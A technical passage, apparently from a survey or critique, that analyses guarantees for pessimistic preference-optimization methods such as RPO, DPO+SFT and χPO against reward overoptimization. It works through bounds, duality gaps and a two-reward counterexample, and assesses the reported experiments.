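For five fixed reward models with R = 1, 60,000 comparisons, C = 1 and a target with a KL divergence of 0.69, the bound is 0.15, which is informative on a scale from 0 to 1. With R = 5 the bound is about 240, although no shortfall can exceed 5. Most of this increase is avoidable. The constant κ is meant to be the smallest slope of the logistic function between −R and R, but that slope is e^R/(1 + e^R)², which is e^R times κ. With the exact slope, the same proof replaces (1 + e^R)² with e^R + 2 + e^(−R). At R = 5 this reduces the factor from about 22,000 to 150 and the bound to 1.6.

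### The bound for the min-max policy

RPO minimizes a loss derived from the min-max problem, so Theorem 5.3 does not apply to it directly. By Corollary 5.7, if the class also satisfies Assumption 5.5 (compact, with φ convex-like), the min-max policy solves the max-min problem, and the theorem's bound applies to it too. The corollary has no separate statistical argument, so it gives no guarantee if the exchange fails.

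One can extend the corollary to a positive duality gap δ, which Liu and colleagues do not do. By the earlier bound on the KL divergence between the max-min and min-max policies, their expected rewards differ by at most

R · √(δ/(2ηβ)).

Since ηβ shrinks like 1/N, this extra term shrinks like 1/√N only if the gap shrinks like 1/N². For the five reward models above with R = 1, η is 0.0031 and β is 0.0041, so keeping the extra term below 0.01 requires a gap below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A larger gap may be harmless, but this argument does not prove that it is.

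Corollary 5.8 extends the guarantee to new prompts. If no prompt is more than k times as frequent in use as in training, the min-max policy's shortfall against the best policy is at most k times the bound for training prompts. To show that k is moderate in their experiments, Liu and colleagues represent each prompt by 1,536 numbers, project these onto two dimensions, and plot the training prompts together with those of two benchmarks. The point clouds overlap, but this is weak evidence because prompts that are far apart in the original 1,536 dimensions can coincide in the plot.

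### Linear rewards and coverage of the learned policy

Mei and colleagues prove their offline guarantee, Theorem 2, directly for the min-max policy. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of d fixed features, which makes the reward class convex, and their proof uses the saddle point. For a fixed β, they measure how far the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty falls below the highest value any policy can achieve.

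The bound measures feature vectors by a length that counts a direction more heavily the less the comparisons vary along it. A direction with no comparisons counts √N times its ordinary length. Let T be this length for the target's average features, and let κ_D be the length of the difference between the average features of the learned policy and those of the calibration policy. If the true and fitted weight vectors have length at most B, the shortfall is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

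[(e^B · (√d + κ_D) + B) · T + e^B · κ_D² + B · κ_D + 1] / √N.

Liu and colleagues' coefficient C depends only on the target and the baseline, which are fixed before training, whereas κ_D depends on the policy that training returns. If that policy differs from the calibration policy in a direction not covered by the data, κ_D can be as large as 2√N, and the bound then grows with N instead of shrinking. Mei and colleagues therefore claim the 1/√N rate only for data with sufficient coverage. A developer can still compute κ_D after training, since it involves only known features.

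The dependence on the learned policy seems to come from the proof, not from the method. The saddle-point inequality, with its two losses in the right order, implies that the fitted reward r̂ overstates the learned policy's value by at most [total loss of r* − total loss of r̂]/√N. The true reward's total loss exceeds the smallest possible loss only by order d, however large N is, so this step needs no κ_D² term. Corollary 5.7 also covers linear rewards if the permitted weights form a closed, bounded and convex set, and it contains nothing like κ_D.

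The definition of T also needs correcting. Suppose there are ten responses and each has its own feature, so that the class contains every reward with the required zero average. Comparisons depend only on score differences, so they never vary along the direction that raises all ten scores together. The target's features always have a component in that direction, so T is at least √(N/10) and the first term of the bound never goes to zero. Because rewards average zero under the calibration policy, subtracting that policy's average features from the target's removes this component without changing any expected reward in the proof.

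### When a reward class with two members fails

Huang and colleagues call a guarantee "single-policy" if the number of comparisons it requires depends only on how well the data cover the target policy. They measure coverage by averaging π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over responses from the target. An "all-policy" guarantee depends on the worst value of this measure over all policies in the class, and even a method with no pessimism can achieve it. They prove that the loss RPO uses, which they call DPO+SFT (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), has no single-policy guarantee in general when the policy class is not convex.

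A class of two rewards is enough to show how this can happen. Let the data be N comparisons between responses drawn from π_ref, which is also the baseline.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability under π_ref | about ½ | about ½ | 1/N² | 1/N² |
| r₁ | 1 | 1 − 1/log N | 2 | 0 |
| r₂ | 1 | 1 − 1/log N | 0 | 2 |

The chance that c or d appears in the data is at most 4/N, or 0.04% for 10,000 comparisons. If neither appears, r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well. They also have the same min-max value, because they differ only by swapping c and d, so no choice of η can distinguish them. If the computation returns r₁ when the truth is r₂, the outcome depends on β.

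- **β at most 1/(2 log N).** The factor exp(1/β) is then at least N², which cancels the low reference probability of c. The KL-optimal policy for r₁ gives c at least 63%. Since c is truly worth 0, the policy falls short of "always a" by at least 0.63, however many comparisons there are.
- **β above 1/(2 log N).** The penalty may now keep the policy away from c, but it also blurs the difference between a and b. The odds of b against a are at least e^(−2), or 0.135. The shortfall is therefore at least about 0.12/log N, which for large N is far more than 1/√N. For a million comparisons the two numbers are 0.0086 and 0.001.

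Theorem 5.3 sets β to 1/√N, which for large N is well inside the range where the loss is constant. At N = 10,000, the min-max policy gives c almost always, and its loss is 1.

Most premises of the positive results hold in this example. The class contains the true reward, its scores are bounded, and it is compact because it is finite. The target "always a" is well covered: Huang and colleagues' measure is about 2, and Liu and colleagues' C is zero because both rewards give the target the same advantage over π_ref. The max-min policy does well because it makes c and d equally likely, so at β = 1/√N it almost always gives a. The premise that φ is convex-like fails because the class lacks the average of r₁ and r₂, which scores both c and d 1. If the class included this average, the min-max policy would again almost always give a.

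Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO+SFT is insufficient to mitigate overoptimization. They are right about guarantees for arbitrary classes, but this class is special because r₁ and r₂ are exactly tied and nothing else in the class could break the tie.

They are also surprised that the optimistic online version of the loss has a guarantee for general policy classes without a convexity condition, a 2024 result they credit to Xie and colleagues. The difference makes sense because the online version doesn't require exchanging the maximum and minimum.

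### A stronger penalty instead of an adversary

To remedy this, Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. Up to a constant factor, the chi-squared divergence of a policy is its coverage measure minus 1, so the new penalty increases directly as the policy moves away from the data.

In the example with N = 10,000, the policy "always c" has a KL divergence of log N² = 18.4. At β = 0.01 the KL penalty is therefore 0.18, less than the apparent gain of 1 from moving to c. The policy's chi-squared divergence is about 10⁸, so at the same β the chi-squared penalty is about a million. Even if a developer optimizes the wrong reward r₁, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty gives c a probability of about one in two million.

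This approach uses an ordinary fitted reward, so there is no inner minimum to exchange with the maximum. Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee without the convexity condition. They keep some KL penalty because the mixed penalty still lets them write the reward in terms of the policy. In practice, χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with another function of that ratio.

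### A 2026 result without pessimism

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies a game between two policies, such as two language models that each try to produce the response people prefer. Each policy has its own KL penalty, and the payoff for a pair of responses is unknown. The algorithm fits the payoff to the data by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, without any pessimism. The exploitability of the resulting policies shrinks like 1/n for n observations, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier pessimistic methods achieved 1/√n.

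The faster rate comes from the KL penalty. A policy's loss against a best response is β times a KL divergence, which is at most (Δ/β)²/2, where Δ is the largest difference between the two policies' payoffs. The loss is therefore at most Δ²/(2β), so small errors in the payoff have a much smaller effect on the outcome. The same calculation applies to a single policy and a fitted reward. If every fitted score is within ε of the true score, the KL-optimal policy for the fitted reward falls short of the best achievable value of expected reward minus the KL penalty by at most ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.005.

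This does not make the max-min problem unnecessary for preference training, because the setting differs in three ways that matter.

The two-policy game itself includes a minimizing player, the second policy, so an algorithm for it can omit pessimism and still contain a maximum and a minimum. In φ, the minimizing player is a reward model that the developer adds only to guard against scarce data.

The result also assumes much more coverage. The data must cover every policy that either player could switch to while the other stays at equilibrium. If no comparison involves c, a switch to "always c" is uncovered and the theorem does not apply, though this is exactly the case pessimism is meant to handle. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that games between two policies need such coverage. Huang and colleagues similarly prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences,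 which need not come from a reward. Learning a single policy from Bradley–Terry preferences can require less coverage, but only if the method is pessimistic or uses a suitable penalty.

The 1/n rate holds for a fixed β and an objective that includes the KL penalty. Theorem 5.3 concerns expected reward alone, with β shrinking like 1/√N. With that β, if ε² is of order 1/N, then ε²/(2β) is of order 1/√N, so the faster rate is lost.

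### Experiments with the loss

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues date from 2024. Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, each with DPO and with RPO. The two methods shared all settings except RPO's added likelihood term, which used preferred responses as the baseline. GPT-4 compared the answers to 200 held-out prompts per model, and Liu and colleagues kept 150 of these after removing unusable judgements. They also ran two public benchmarks that GPT-4 scores. MT-Bench gives marks from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 reports the percentage of wins against GPT-4, here adjusted for length.

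| | Mistral-based | Gemma-based |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| RPO's win rate against DPO | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench, RPO and DPO | 7.38 and 7.28 | 7.92 and 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO and DPO | 23.28% and 21.15% | 15.51% and 15.36% |

RPO does better in every comparison, but the differences are small. With 150 examples, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so win rates of 56% and 54% are about 1.5 and 1 standard errors above 50%. The training configuration lists a single random seed, so the results do not show how much the scores vary between training runs.

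Liu and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of preferred responses during training. It fell substantially under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO, which they interpret as evidence of less overoptimization. But RPO's added term directly rewards a high probability for these responses, so one would expect the same curve whatever the reason for adding the term.

Mei and colleagues started with synthetic problems in which they knew the true rewards. One had ten responses with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other had 50 responses and a context of two random numbers, with rewards that were linear in ten features. The reference, calibration and data-collecting policies were the same. Averaged over 50 runs, the pessimistic loss gave a consistently smaller shortfall than ordinary reward fitting, and both shortfalls shrank with more data.

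Maximum and minimum can be exchanged in both problems. The implied rewards include every reward up to a shift in the ten-response problem and form a linear class in the other, so both classes are convex. In the ten-response problem, a minimizing reward exists because the calibration policy gives every response a positive probability. These runs therefore test the loss where the theory applies and do not test it when the reward class is not convex.

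For language models, Mei and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark with 1,172 test questions. They paired the correct answer to each training question with each of the wrong ones. They then trained Flan-T5-XL and the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for 3,000 steps, measuring accuracy every 500. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 steps and kept falling, while the new loss's accuracy held up. The new loss also outperformed IPO, another method that trains directly on preferences, on all three models.

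When the calibration responses are correct answers, the likelihood term is supervised training. The experiments compare the method only with DPO and IPO, not with a model trained on that term alone, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from imitation. Earlier methods used similar terms without a max-min argument, so the good results are stronger evidence that the loss works than that the max-min argument explains why.

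Mei and colleagues also tested the optimistic version, with three rounds of new comparisons. Its best length-adjusted result on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.53%, compared with 22.19% for DPO, a figure taken from another paper. These runs provide no evidence about the exchange.

### How one could test for a gap

All these experiments evaluate the policy that the final loss produces. None of them estimates the duality gap or looks for the policy's worst-case reward. An upper bound on the gap would not require solving the max-min problem. A policy π_θ trained with RPO is the exact best response to its own implied reward r̂, so

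δ ≤ φ(π_θ, r̂) − min over r in R of φ(π_θ, r).

To estimate the right-hand side, a developer can freeze the policy and train one adversarial reward model from the same class, starting at r̂. The KL penalty is the same in both terms and cancels, so the test needs only the comparisons and samples from the trained and baseline policies. In the class with only (1, 0) and (0, 1), at η = β = 1, the adversary would lower φ by 0.462. This drop is well above the actual gap of 0.120, but it equals the difference between the policy's apparent and real protection.

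A large fall would show that the policy and its implied reward are not a saddle point, either because the gap is positive or because training stopped early. A small fall would be less conclusive because gradient descent may not find the worst reward.
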